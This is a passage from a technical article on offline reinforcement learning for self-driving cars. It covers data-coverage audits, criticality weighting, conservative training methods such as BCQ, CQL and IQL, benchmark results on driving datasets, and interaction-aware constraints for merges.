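Van Remmerden and colleagues trace the result to two features of scheduling. Every schedule has the same number of steps, however bad it is, and the reward at each step measures exactly what the user wants. They removed each feature in turn. When each step had a 10 per cent chance of ending the episode, the gap rose from 11.6 to 39.1 per cent after training on random data, and from 11.9 to 27.4 per cent for the simple rules. Random data also lost its lead when the rewards were approximate or came only at the end.

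Random driving would violate both conditions, because crashes would cut most drives short and a driving reward only approximates good driving. The scheduling result therefore doesn't justify collecting random driving, though variety among competent drivers may still help.

### Comparing the log with what the policy will do

SACo gives equal credit for every occupied bin, even one that the new policy will never need. The coverage coefficient instead compares the log with the driving that a particular policy, the target policy, would do:

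C = the largest value of d(s, a) ÷ μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of time the target policy spends taking action a in situation s, and μ(s, a) is the share of the log taken up by the same combination. If left turns across oncoming traffic fill 5 per cent of the target policy's time but 0.1 per cent of the log, their ratio is 50. The coefficient is the largest such ratio, and it is infinite if the policy does something that the log never contains. It also depends on how situations are grouped, because the ratio may be 50 for all left turns but several hundred for turns with an oncoming car three seconds away.

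*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of theoretical guarantees, explains that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows with this coefficient. As a rough guide, Steier considers an estimate below 30 reasonable, advises caution between 30 and 100, and advises against trying to learn an improved policy from that log above 100. A ratio of 50 for left turns would call for a conservative method and a separate evaluation before deployment.

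The theory defines the coefficient for the best possible policy, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice the developer uses a candidate policy and recalculates the coefficient whenever the candidate changes. Good coverage along the candidate's own route may not be enough. Santos and colleagues point out that the Bellman update also uses estimates for neighbouring situations, and errors in those estimates can spread back to the estimates along the route.

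### A test for declining to deploy

The ratios can be estimated without bins by training a classifier to distinguish the log's records from those of the candidate policy, driving in a learned model of the environment. With equal numbers of each, a record that the classifier considers 98 per cent likely to come from the policy has a ratio of about 50. This ratio becomes the record's weight, w. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted records that the log is worth for judging the candidate:

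ESS = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

Suppose a log has 10,000 records, and ten of them show left turns across traffic. If each of those ten has a weight of 50 and each of the others has a weight of about 0.95, the weights add up to about 10,000 and their squares to about 34,000. The effective sample size (ESS), which is the square of the first sum divided by the second, is about 2,940.

The tail of the weights, meaning the largest ones, shows whether a few records dominate the estimate. A leverage score shows how isolated a record is:

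τᵢ = xᵢᵀ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ xᵢ

The vector xᵢ lists the features of record i, the matrix X contains the features of all records, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a score near 1 means that hardly any other record resembles record i. In the simplest case, each manoeuvre has its own on-off feature, and the score is 1 ÷ (n + λ) for a manoeuvre with n records. With λ at 1, a manoeuvre recorded once scores 0.5 and one recorded ten times scores 0.09.

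Steier combines the three measures into a test. The developer goes ahead only if the ESS is at least 200 at every time step, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5. Steier describes these limits as practical defaults, not theoretical cut-offs, and suggests stricter ones where the stakes are higher.

In Steier's worked example, the log contains 5,000 episodes of a random policy in a ten-by-ten maze. It fails all three checks, with an ESS of 74, a weight percentile of 115 and a leverage percentile of 0.81. Adding 200 episodes in which the candidate policy acts with some randomness changes these values to 312, 21 and 0.42, and the log passes. On a road, collecting those extra episodes would mean letting an untested policy drive, so a developer would have to collect them in a simulator, on a test track or with trained human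 drivers.

The test can miss a shortage of data on one manoeuvre, as in the left-turn log. The log's ESS of 2,940 is well above 200, and its 99th-percentile weight is just 0.95 because only one record in a thousand has a weight of 50. If leverage is also low for most records, the log passes, even though all its information about left turns comes from ten records. When the test is run on left turns alone, the ESS is 10 and the log clearly fails. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each manoeuvre that could cause a serious crash.

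If a manoeuvre is missing from the log, there are no records of it to weight, so the developer must also check whether the log contains the actions the candidate policy would take. The procedure caps very large weights to stabilise the estimate. The cap must be above 30, because otherwise the tail test can never fail.

If the log fails, the developer can keep the existing system, hold the candidate closer to the recorded driving or collect the missing data.

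### Why more hours of ordinary driving may not close a gap

If the log with 0.1 per cent left turns is 1,000 hours long, it contains one hour of left turns. Adding another 1,000 hours of similar driving adds a second hour of left turns but leaves the ratio at 50. Adding 1,000 hours of motorway driving instead adds no left turns and raises the ratio to 100. Adding about nine hours of left turns alone to the original log lowers the ratio to 5.

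Logging more of the same driving makes the estimates for recorded actions more precise, but it adds no data on the actions that drivers avoid, such as turning into a four-second gap when everyone waits for a six-second one.

The number of records can also overstate how much driving a log covers. At ten snapshots per second, an hour of left turns contains 36,000 records. If each turn takes eight seconds, those records come from only 450 turns, and neighbouring snapshots are almost identical. Counting separate turns, drivers and junctions is more informative.

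### Finding critical moments and giving them more weight

Some useful counts need no target policy. They include the share of routine driving, such as steady progress in a lane with nobody close by, and the numbers of near misses and recoveries. A near miss is, for example, a moment when the time to collision fell below 2.5 seconds but no crash followed. A recovery is a stretch in which the car drifted or got too close to another road user and then returned to normal driving. Recoveries matter for compounding error because they show how to return to normal driving from situations that a cloned policy reaches by mistake. Near misses include only successful escapes from danger, so a critic cannot learn from them how badly a later reaction would have ended.

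After finding the rare moments, a developer can sample them more often in training, a technique called criticality weighting. Guillen-Perez used more than 100,000 Waymo scenes to compare six versions, which combine three signals of importance with two ways of sampling, by single moments or by whole scenes. He trained policies with CQL and tested them in closed-loop simulation on 1,000 unseen scenes.

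The hand-written danger score combines sudden changes in acceleration or turning, converging paths, closeness to the road edge, distance from the lane centre and the number of road users nearby. The disagreement score measures how much the chosen actions vary among five cloned policies trained on different parts of the data. The rarity score is high when the recorded driver's combination of acceleration and turning is uncommon in the whole dataset.

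| Training data | Collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 16.0% | 29.5% | 63.5% |
| Equal sampling, with an added cloning term | 14.0% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| Danger score, by moment | 8.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% |
| Danger score, by scene | 11.5% | 25.5% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, by moment | 5.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement, by scene | 8.5% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| Rarity, by moment | 6.5% | 16.5% | 79.5% |
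| Rarity, by scene | 9.0% | 17.0% | 78.5% |

Guillen-Perez highlights a fall in the collision rate from 16.0 to 5.5 per cent. He also writes that every policy was trained with a cloning term that faded out over the first fifth of the run, so 14.0 per cent may be the fairer starting point. Compared with that figure, the best weighting still removed about three-fifths of the collisions.

The ranking among the best versions is less certain, because with 1,000 scenes a one-percentage-point difference between two policies could easily be due to chance. All the rates are also multiples of 0.5, which would be very unlikely for unrounded results from 1,000 scenes, so he may have rounded them or used fewer scenes.

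He concludes that sampling by moment favours quick reactions, while sampling by scene favours longer-term planning. Sampling by moment led to lower collision rates with all three signals, which supports the first claim. The planning advantage is less consistent, since with the disagreement score, sampling by scene led to less progress and poorer route-following than sampling by moment.

In his other study of Waymo scenes, an offline policy collided in 4.1 per cent of tests, less often than the best weighted policy did here. The studies used different inputs and rewards, so the rates are not directly comparable, but weighting may help less when the starting policy is stronger.

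Weighting ten left turns so that training samples them 50 times as often still leaves only ten examples, and it gives an error in any of them 50 times the influence. Sudden acceleration, rare actions and disagreement between models can indicate a faulty recording as well as a real emergency. An attacker would also gain more influence per corrupted record by targeting heavily weighted ones.

Sampling whole scenes can also distort the critic's estimate of risk. Suppose one in 1,000 similar approaches to a junction ends with another car cutting in, and training samples each cut-in scene 50 times as often as each of the others. A cut-in then follows about one in 21 of the approaches sampled in training. Unless the developer corrects for this, the critic will undervalue an ordinary approach, and the policy may brake unnecessarily.

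## Choosing a conservative training method

An audit shows where a log has little data, but what the policy does there depends on the training method. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded drivers everywhere. Ordinary Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value, even if no recorded driver ever took it. Conservative methods let the policy improve on the recorded drivers, but they avoid actions with weak support in the log or lower their estimated values.

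"Conservative" here means staying close to the recorded data, not driving cautiously. If the recorded drivers tailgate, a very conservative method produces a policy that tailgates.

The main methods work in four ways. Policy constraints keep the policy's actions near the recorded ones. Value penalties lower the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions. In-sample learning trains the critic without evaluating it on unrecorded actions. Ensemble methods train several critics and use a low estimate where they disagree.

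### Keeping the policy near recorded actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same experience from a simulated hopping robot. One agent chose the actions that produced the data, while the other only learned from the recorded data. The second agent did far worse in every trial, because nothing corrected its overestimates of the actions' values.

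Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model G to produce actions like those in the log for a given situation. The policy draws n actions from G, lets another network ξ adjust each of them by at most Φ, and takes the result with the highest Q-value:

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ, Φ) with the highest Q-value, for a₁ … aₙ drawn from G(s)

When the car is close behind the lorry, G produces a range of braking rates and should almost never produce acceleration. If G doesn't produce acceleration, an inflated Q-value for accelerating does no harm.

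The number of samples n and the adjustment limit Φ control how far the policy can depart from the logged behaviour. BCQ resembles behavioural cloning with one sample and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with very many samples and unlimited adjustment. If 5 per cent of drivers brake hard in a situation, ten samples include hard braking only 40 per cent of the time, so the policy often misses a good action that the log contains. A hundred samples include it 99 per cent of the time. But if G produces an unsupported action once in a hundred draws, a hundred samples will include at least one such action 63 per cent of the time, and the policy will take it if the critic overestimates its value.

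BCQ also trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and combines them in the target for the Bellman update:

r + γ × max over aᵢ of [ λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂) ]

Raising λ gives more weight to the lower estimate, which marks down next situations where the two critics disagree.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simplified BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy when it starts from any recorded situation. The proof requires a finite number of situations, a log of unbroken sequences, and actions that always have the same result in a given situation, which they don't in traffic.

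*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) introduces BEAR, which restricts the actions a policy may take but not how often it takes them. If 5 per cent of drivers braked hard, the policy may brake hard every time. BEAR solves a constrained problem:

maximise the lowest of K critics' estimates, subject to MMD(policy's actions, logged actions) ≤ ε

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It compares two sets of sampled actions by their average similarity k within and between the sets:

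MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

MMD is near zero when the policy's actions and the logged ones look alike. The BEAR paper reports that with fairly small samples, MMD mostly reflects whether the two sets of actions lie in the same range, and how often each action occurs matters little. A very small limit ε on MMD pushes the policy towards copying the drivers, and a large one allows actions that the logged data doesn't support.

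BEAR assumes that the developer can tell which actions the drivers would have considered in each situation. The same traffic situation almost never recurs exactly, so a network has to infer these actions from similar moments. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a model of the behaviour policy is hard to learn when the data comes from many sources, as it does in fleet logs.

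TD3+BC is simpler. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes TD3, an existing online method, and adds a cloning term to the policy's objective. The policy maximises the average of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where λ = α ÷ (average size of the Q-values)

Here, a is the logged action. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between the two terms the same when the developer rescales the rewards.

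Suppose the driver braked at 3 metres per second squared, an action of −3, and the critic wrongly adds 2 to the value for each extra metre per second squared of acceleration. The objective is then highest at −3 + λ. With an average Q-value of 10 and α at 2.5, λ is 0.25, so the critic's error does little damage and the policy brakes at 2.75 instead of 3. With α at 30, λ is 3 and the policy doesn't brake.

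The cloning term in TD3+BC pulls the policy towards every logged action equally, good or bad, and towards the average of those actions. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to steer straight at it. TD3+BC therefore relies on data in which most drivers acted reasonably and their actions in a given situation were similar.

The method matched more complex methods on simulated robots with less than half the computation. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a standard baseline and improves on it by adding design choices from later work.

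### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Kumar and colleagues leave the policy free and change the critic. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the critic's training loss:

loss = α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) of the logged actions ] + ½ × (Bellman error)²

The first term in the brackets is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when the critic assigns some action a much higher value than the logged actions.

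Take the earlier example of the short gap, where the critic gives braking (logged) a value of 10 and accelerating (unlogged) a value of 12. The penalty is

log(e¹⁰ + e¹²) − 10 ≈ 12.13 − 10 = 2.13

Its gradient is e¹² ÷ (e¹⁰ + e¹²) ≈ 0.88 for accelerating and e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + e¹²) − 1 ≈ −0.88 for braking. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the value of accelerating and raises the value of braking with equal weight.

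With α and the step size both at 1, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes the value of accelerating to 11.12 and the value of braking to 10.88. A second step changes them to 10.56 and 11.44, so the policy brakes again. The Bellman term pulls the value of braking back towards 10, because the log records what braking led to, but no logged data raises the value of accelerating again. The penalty's gradient shrinks as the gap between the two values widens, and it is below 0.01 once accelerating is valued 5 below braking.

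Most situations in a log contain several actions in different proportions. If the log covers all of them and the critic can represent each value separately, each update lowers an action's estimate by

α × (policy's share ÷ log's share − 1)

Suppose 5 per cent of drivers braked hard and the policy would do so half the time. The estimate for hard braking then falls by α × (0.5 ÷ 0.05 − 1) = 9α, while the estimates for the other actions rise by about 0.47α on average. A large α can therefore stop the policy from braking hard when hard braking is correct and the few records of it are accurate, but a very small α leaves the values of unlogged actions overestimated.

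Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, CQL does not overestimate the policy's value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action may still be too high. The required α shrinks as the number of records grows. To simplify the proof, they assume that every action appears at least once in each recorded situation, which no driving log satisfies.

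### Learning only from recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid unlogged actions when training the critic. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), adds a network V(s) that estimates how much a situation is worth if the driver takes one of the better logged actions. V minimises an uneven squared error:

|τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

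The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. When τ is above 0.5, the error counts more if the logged action is worth more than V. The resulting V is called an expectile.

Suppose half the drivers in the same situation braked early, which is worth 10, and half braked late, which is worth 4. V is their average, 7, when τ is 0.5. It rises to 8.2 when τ is 0.7, the default in the code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and to 9.4 when τ is 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 10, the value of the best logged action. The inflated value of 12 for accelerating never enters the calculation, because nobody in the log accelerated.

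The critic then learns from the target r + γV(s′). A separate step trains the policy by cloning, but gives each logged action the weight

exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

With β at 0, this is ordinary behavior cloning. With τ at 0.9, early braking gets 20 times the weight of late braking when β is 0.5, and about 400 times when β is 1.

IQL assumes that the log contains good actions and that the critic scores them above the others. If only 5 per cent of drivers braked early, a τ of 0.9 gives a V of 5.9, and reaching 9.0 would take a τ of 0.99. But a τ that high makes V depend on the few highest estimates, which may be errors. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ cut IQL's total return by 16.2 per cent. If τ or β is too low, the policy copies the average driver.

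Kostrikov and colleagues also had to keep IQL from overvaluing actions that happened to turn out well. They therefore designed it to favour high values only when comparing actions, and to average over the outcomes that follow each action. For tailgating, this average is accurate only if the log also contains the emergencies that tailgating drivers encountered.

### Using a low estimate from several critics

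Critics that start from different random weights tend to agree where the log has many records and differ where it has few. Ensemble methods use that disagreement as a measure of support. A common target for the Bellman update is

r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_K(s′, a′))

Suppose five critics estimate the value of accelerating at 12, 7, 3, −8 and −20, and of braking at 10.2, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 9.8. If each action is scored by its lowest estimate, accelerating gets −20 and braking gets 9.8, so the policy brakes. Some methods instead score each action by the mean estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

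The number of critics, K, controls how pessimistic the value estimate is. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, their lowest estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two critics, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with fifty. Overestimates remain if K is too small, and the policy can end up avoiding every uncommon action if K is too large.

The method fails if all the critics make the same mistake. They learn from the same log and usually use the same type of network, so they may all give accelerating a value of about 12. Kumar and colleagues found that the minimum over an ensemble still tended to overestimate on three robot tasks where CQL did not. EDAC, a later ensemble method, trains its critics to differ.

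*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) reports average scores of 82.9 for EDAC and 67.4 for CQL on 15 robot datasets from the D4RL benchmark. An expert scores about 100 on this scale.

### Signs of too much or too little conservatism

When a method is not conservative enough, the Q-values often keep rising during training, sometimes above the highest possible return. Fujimoto and colleagues saw this even with expert data. A standard method soon chose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and the robot failed to learn. In driving, the policy would also choose actions far from the logged ones and earn much less in simulation than the critic predicted.

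A policy trained with too much conservatism drives almost exactly like a behavior-cloned policy and ignores better actions that some recorded drivers took. Low Q-values are not a reliable sign of this problem, because CQL is designed to produce low estimates, which do no harm if they still rank the actions correctly.

To choose how conservative the training should be, a developer can train policies at several settings and plot each policy's simulated return against the distance between its actions and the logged actions. If the return rises with distance and then collapses, the best setting lies just before the collapse. Without a simulator, this choice is much harder because the developer has only the critic's estimates.

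Jiang and colleagues point out that, whatever the setting, methods that avoid unfamiliar actions offer little help once the car is already in an unfamiliar situation, where the log may have little or no data on any action. Their method, DASP, rewards the policy for actions that lead back to situations common in the log. It averaged 89.0 on the 15 robot datasets.

### Seven methods on 19 driving datasets

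In *AD4RL*, Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024) compared seven methods in simulated traffic. The methods date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are partly out of date, but they show how much the methods' ranking depends on the logged data used for training.

One dataset comes from human drivers on the US-101 highway, recorded by NGSIM, a traffic project of the US Federal Highway Administration. The other 18 come from simulation, with six for each of three scenarios: a highway, a road that loses lanes, and slow traffic that the car has to overtake ("cut-in"). In each scenario, one dataset comes from hand-written driver models (labelled "human-like"). Three come from a policy that was fully trained online ("final"), partly trained ("medium") or untrained ("random"). The remaining two are equal mixtures of final with medium and final with random. Each dataset holds about a million records.

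Besides cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL and EDAC, the benchmark includes DDPG+BC, which adds the cloning term of TD3+BC to an older online method. It also includes PLAS, which trains a generator of log-like actions and lets the policy control only the generator's input. Lee and colleagues trained each method from five random starting points (seeds) and ran each policy ten times. The score rewards speed, useful lane changes and safe distances, and penalises accidents. Six of the 19 datasets illustrate the spread:

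| Dataset | Cloning | DDPG+BC | BCQ | CQL | IQL | EDAC | PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, NGSIM human data | 1,202 | 1,447 | 1,502 | 1,261 | 1,262 | 1,253 | 1,468 |
| Highway, final | 1,566 | 822 | 1,563 | 1,473 | 1,538 | 1,219 | 1,551 |
| Highway, final and medium | 1,543 | 21 | 1,450 | 1,435 | 1,615 | 1,182 | 1,431 |
| Highway, random | 622 | −2 | 884 | −10 | 434 | 1,267 | 1,543 |
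| Lane reduction, human-like | 1,161 | 960 | 1,450 | 470 | 1,444 | 167 | 1,228 |
| Cut-in, final and random | 600 | 1,135 | 1,426 | 1,102 | 799 | 946 | 1,655 |

BCQ did best on the human data, but not all the differences are reliable. The reported ranges, two standard deviations either side of the average, overlap slightly for BCQ (1,401 to 1,603) and cloning (985 to 1,419). CQL's lead of 59 points over cloning is well within the spread.

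Of the 19 datasets, IQL has the highest average on six, PLAS on five, BCQ on four, cloning on two, and EDAC and DDPG+BC on one each. CQL never comes first and scores below cloning on 12. The best method varies somewhat with the type of data. IQL leads on all three mixtures of final and medium data, PLAS on all three random datasets, and BCQ on the human recordings and two of the three human-like datasets.

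The random highway data shows how the type of log can reverse a ranking of methods. An untrained policy spreads its actions widely, so each one makes up only a small share of the log. If there were 20 equally common actions and the new policy always chose the best one, CQL would lower that action's estimated value by α × (1 ÷ 0.05 − 1) = 19α, which can easily exceed the action's real advantage. In contrast, PLAS's constraint hardly restricts the policy on such a log, because almost every action is in the support.

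This explanation fits *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random data rose. But in Kumar and colleagues' own tests, CQL scored higher than cloning on all three purely random robot datasets (35.4 against 2.1 on one of them). A smaller α might have improved CQL's performance on the highway.

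Cloning scores 622 on random data, which is surprisingly high for a copy of an untrained driver. A clone trained on squared error learns the average of the random actions. Left and right lane changes cancel out in that average, and acceleration and braking may too, so the car mostly keeps its lane and speed.

EDAC seems to have failed in a different way. It scored between 946.16 and 946.18 on all six cut-in datasets, whether the data came from a trained policy or a random one, so it probably learned the same fixed behaviour each time. That would also explain why it ranked first on the human-like highway data, where most methods did badly. EDAC's clear lead over CQL on simulated robots did not carry over to these tests.

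Small implementation choices can matter as much as the choice of method. In the IQL experiments of *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, leaving out reward normalisation cut the total return by 17.2 per cent, slightly more than the high τ did, and changing the policy's learning rate cut it by 14.4 per cent. If a developer compares methods at their default settings, differences in the results may therefore come from the settings rather than the methods.

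No method is best in every case because each depends on a different condition. TD3+BC needs a log of reasonably good driving, IQL needs the log to contain some good actions, BCQ needs a generator that reproduces the logged actions accurately, and ensembles need critics that disagree about actions the log covers poorly.

### CQL against cloning on Waymo's data

CQL did much better in Guillen-Perez's comparison on 1,000 unseen Waymo scenes. The clone described earlier was the strongest of three. It used a transformer, a type of network that can relate each road user to the others, and the CQL policy used the same one. Of the other two clones, one received all the inputs as a single list of numbers and the other processed road users and map points separately.

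| Policy | Success | Collision | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, single list | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% | 8.9% |
| Clone, separate inputs | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% |
| Clone, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% | 18.9% |
| CQL, transformer | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 53.2% |

A gap of 37 percentage points in success is far too large to come from the choice of scenes. However, Guillen-Perez's conclusion that reinforcement learning is essential for robust driving is too broad, given several features of the experiment.

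The best clone and the CQL policy both received waypoints from the recorded driver's future path, so the waypoints do not by themselves explain the gap between them. But the CQL policy was also rewarded for progress along that path and penalised for straying from it. The task was therefore close to following a given line while avoiding the vehicle ahead. A simple path-following controller with automatic braking might also have done well, but the experiment did not include one as a baseline.

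The best behaviour-cloned policy failed in 82.7 per cent of scenes, even though it had information about where the driver would go and almost never left the road. In about half of all scenes, it did not succeed, collide or leave the road. In one dense traffic scene, it drove in circles. Its error was noticeably higher on the validation data than on the training data, which is a sign of overfitting, so earlier stopping or stronger regularisation might have improved it.

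The measure of success is also unclear. The CQL policy was counted as successful in more scenes than it reached the goal in, so a scene could count as a success even if the policy didn't reach the goal. The results give one figure per policy, with no measure of variation between training runs, although early CQL runs diverged before the set-up was changed.

The experiment shows that CQL can learn a usable policy from human driving data, even with α at 10, but not how much CQL would improve on a good clone. A more informative test would replace the waypoints with an ordinary navigation route, tune the clone as carefully as the CQL policy, and train each several times.

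### When cloning is the better choice

Offline reinforcement learning can gain on cloning only if the critic can tell the better recorded actions from the worse ones.

Theory describes the trade-off through worst-case bounds. A clone's extra cost is at most T²ε, as explained earlier, where T is the number of steps and ε the rate of copying errors. For methods that learn values, Santos and colleagues review bounds of the form

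loss ≤ C × F + E

C measures how badly the log covers the situations a policy might reach, F is the error from the network's limited ability to represent the true values, and E is the error from limited data and training. Poor coverage multiplies the representation error F. Cloning therefore has the advantage when copying is easy, drives are short and the log is narrow. Long drives and good coverage favour a critic. The bounds are too loose to predict actual scores.

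Kumar and colleagues give a guarantee for CQL that compares it directly with the recorded drivers. In words, it states that with high probability

new policy's return ≥ recorded drivers' return + estimated gain − sampling error

The estimated gain is the new policy's improvement over the drivers, as estimated from the log. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records per situation, so halving it takes four times as much data. The sampling error also grows with the discount factor γ, through the factor γ ÷ (1 − γ)², which is 380 when γ is 0.95 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. If the drivers were already good, the estimated gain is small and the sampling error can easily exceed it. The guarantee then allows the new policy to be worse than the drivers.

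Sampling error is especially large in driving because crashes are rare. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −50, and two ways of merging end in a crash 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent of the time. Their expected values differ by only 0.25, and the developer would need about 2,400 independent examples of each merge before that difference exceeded twice its standard error. With fewer examples, the critic may well assign a higher value to the more dangerous merge, while a clone would reproduce the drivers' mixture of the two merges. A reward for keeping a safe distance reduces the number of examples needed, provided that distance predicts crashes.

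Experiments mostly agree with the theory. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the offline methods of its time on data from a single behaviour policy, and the methods did not outperform that policy. Fujimoto and colleagues found that cloning did best on expert data, but BCQ did much better than cloning when the expert acted at random 30 per cent of the time and its other actions were noisy.

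Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast on three simulated robots. With expert data, cloning scored 107.0, 109.0 and 125.7, and CQL scored 104.8, 109.9 and 153.9. With mixtures of random and expert data, cloning scored 1.3, 0.7 and 10.1, and CQL scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5. CQL's large lead on the third robot with expert data shows that cloning is not always the better choice when the logs are good.

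Results on human data are less consistent. In a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, the better version of CQL scored 55.8 on human demonstrations, while cloning scored 34.4. On a related dataset that a cloned policy had partly generated, cloning scored 56.9 and the better version of CQL scored 40.3.

In driving, cloning matched the best offline RL methods on AD4RL's final highway data, scoring 1,566 to BCQ's 1,563. Selim and colleagues' more recent nuPlan results also show little difference between cloning and offline RL when the clone is strong. Both cases involve competent driving, as do most fleet logs.

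It makes sense to train a behavioral clone first, since this takes little compute and needs no reward function. The developer can also train a second clone on only the best-scoring tenth of the drives. If an offline RL method beats neither clone in closed-loop tests over several training runs, its critic has added nothing useful.

The table gives a starting point for each type of log, based on results from simulated robots and traffic. The entry for random data relies mainly on AD4RL.

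| Type of log | Try first | Compare with | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent drivers who act alike | Behavioural cloning | TD3+BC with a small α | The offline policy departs from the drivers but does no better in simulation |
| Human drivers of mixed skill | BCQ or IQL | A clone of the best drives | Rare good actions disappear because n, τ or β is too low |
| Good and mediocre machine drivers | IQL | CQL at several values of α | A high τ favours a few overrated records |
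| Mostly random actions with wide coverage | PLAS, or BCQ with many samples | CQL with a small α | CQL's penalty outweighs real differences between actions |
| Good coverage in some areas and little in others | An ensemble method or CQL | IQL | The critics agree on a wrong value, or the policy does the same thing whatever the log |
| Many wrong rewards or positions | Repair the log, then IQL or its variant Robust IQL | A clone of the repaired log | Wrong records receive the highest values |
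| A safety-critical manoeuvre is missing | None until the developer collects the data | The existing driving system | Good average scores hide the missing manoeuvre |

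## Adapting conservative methods to traffic

Conservative methods check whether the log supports the car's own action. In traffic, the result of an action also depends on what other drivers do. A merge may be common in the log but appear only when the driver behind yields.

Suppose the recorded drivers usually merged only after the driver behind signalled that they would make room, but the recorded state omits the signal. The driver behind yielded in 97 per cent of the logged merges. A smooth merge is worth 10, a merge in front of a driver who holds speed is worth −50, and waiting is worth 5. The critic's estimate for merging is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−50) = 8.2, above the 5 for waiting, so the policy merges without waiting for the signal. If only half the drivers it meets yield, the actual value of merging is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20.

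CQL, IQL and ensembles offer little protection here, because merging is a common logged action and every critic learns from the same smooth merges.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in some offline methods that treat a drive as one long sequence and search for the continuation with the highest return. In the paper's example, one action returns 10 or −10 with equal chance, and another returns 6 or 4. The first averages 0 and the second 5, but the search picks the first because it can return 10, as if the car could also choose how the traffic responds. The proposed remedy is to train separate models of the car's choices and the traffic's responses, then favour actions that still do well in the worst predicted future. This requires examples of the bad outcome, and the log in the merge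 example has very few.

### When a familiar path loses its support

Selim and colleagues use the term interaction distribution shift for cases in which the car's path is familiar but rarely appears in the log together with what the other road users did. Their method, Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), penalises such paths during training.

Take a logged scene in which the human driver waited and the driver behind held speed. ICDP replaces the human's path with a candidate from the policy, here a merge, and leaves the other driver's path as recorded. The loss of joint support measures how much rarer the new pair is than the recorded one:

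Δ_J = log [ p(logged path, others' paths) ÷ p(candidate path, others' paths) ]

All the probabilities describe the log, given the same scene. The probability of a pair is the probability of the car's path times the probability of the others' paths given the car's. The loss therefore splits exactly into two parts:

Δ_J = Δ_E + Δ_I

Δ_E = log [ p(logged path) ÷ p(candidate path) ]

Δ_I = log [ p(others' paths, given the logged path) ÷ p(others' paths, given the candidate path) ]

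Δ_E is the loss of support for the car's own path, and Δ_I is the interaction shift.

Suppose drivers waited in 20 per cent of similar scenes and merged in 25 per cent. The driver behind held speed after 60 per cent of the waits but only 3 per cent of the merges. Replacing the wait with a merge gives

Δ_E = ln(0.20 ÷ 0.25) = −0.22

Δ_I = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.03) = 3.00

The total is 2.77 before rounding. A constraint on only the car's path would slightly favour the merge, because merging is the more common action. But the probability of the whole interaction has fallen by a factor of 16, from 0.12 to 0.0075. Real paths vary continuously, so the method uses probability densities, but the arithmetic is the same.

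### Estimating the interaction shift with two classifiers

Estimating these densities directly would be very hard because each one covers the movements of dozens of road users over several seconds. ICDP trains two classifiers instead. The joint classifier receives the scene, the car's path and the other road users' paths, and learns to distinguish recorded combinations from those in which a candidate path has replaced the car's. The path classifier learns the same task without the other road users' paths.

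Each classifier outputs a score. If the classifier is ideal and trains on equal numbers of recorded and substituted examples, its score is the logarithm of how much more likely an example is to be recorded than substituted. Both scores depend on how often the policy proposes a given path. Subtracting one from the other removes that dependence:

joint score − path score = log [ p(others' paths, given the car's path) ÷ p(others' paths) ]

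To continue the example, suppose the driver behind holds speed in 30 per cent of similar scenes overall, and the policy proposes waiting 10 per cent of the time and merging 50 per cent of the time.

| | Logged path (wait) | Candidate path (merge) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score | 1.39 | −3.00 |
| Path score | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Joint score minus path score | 0.69 | −2.30 |

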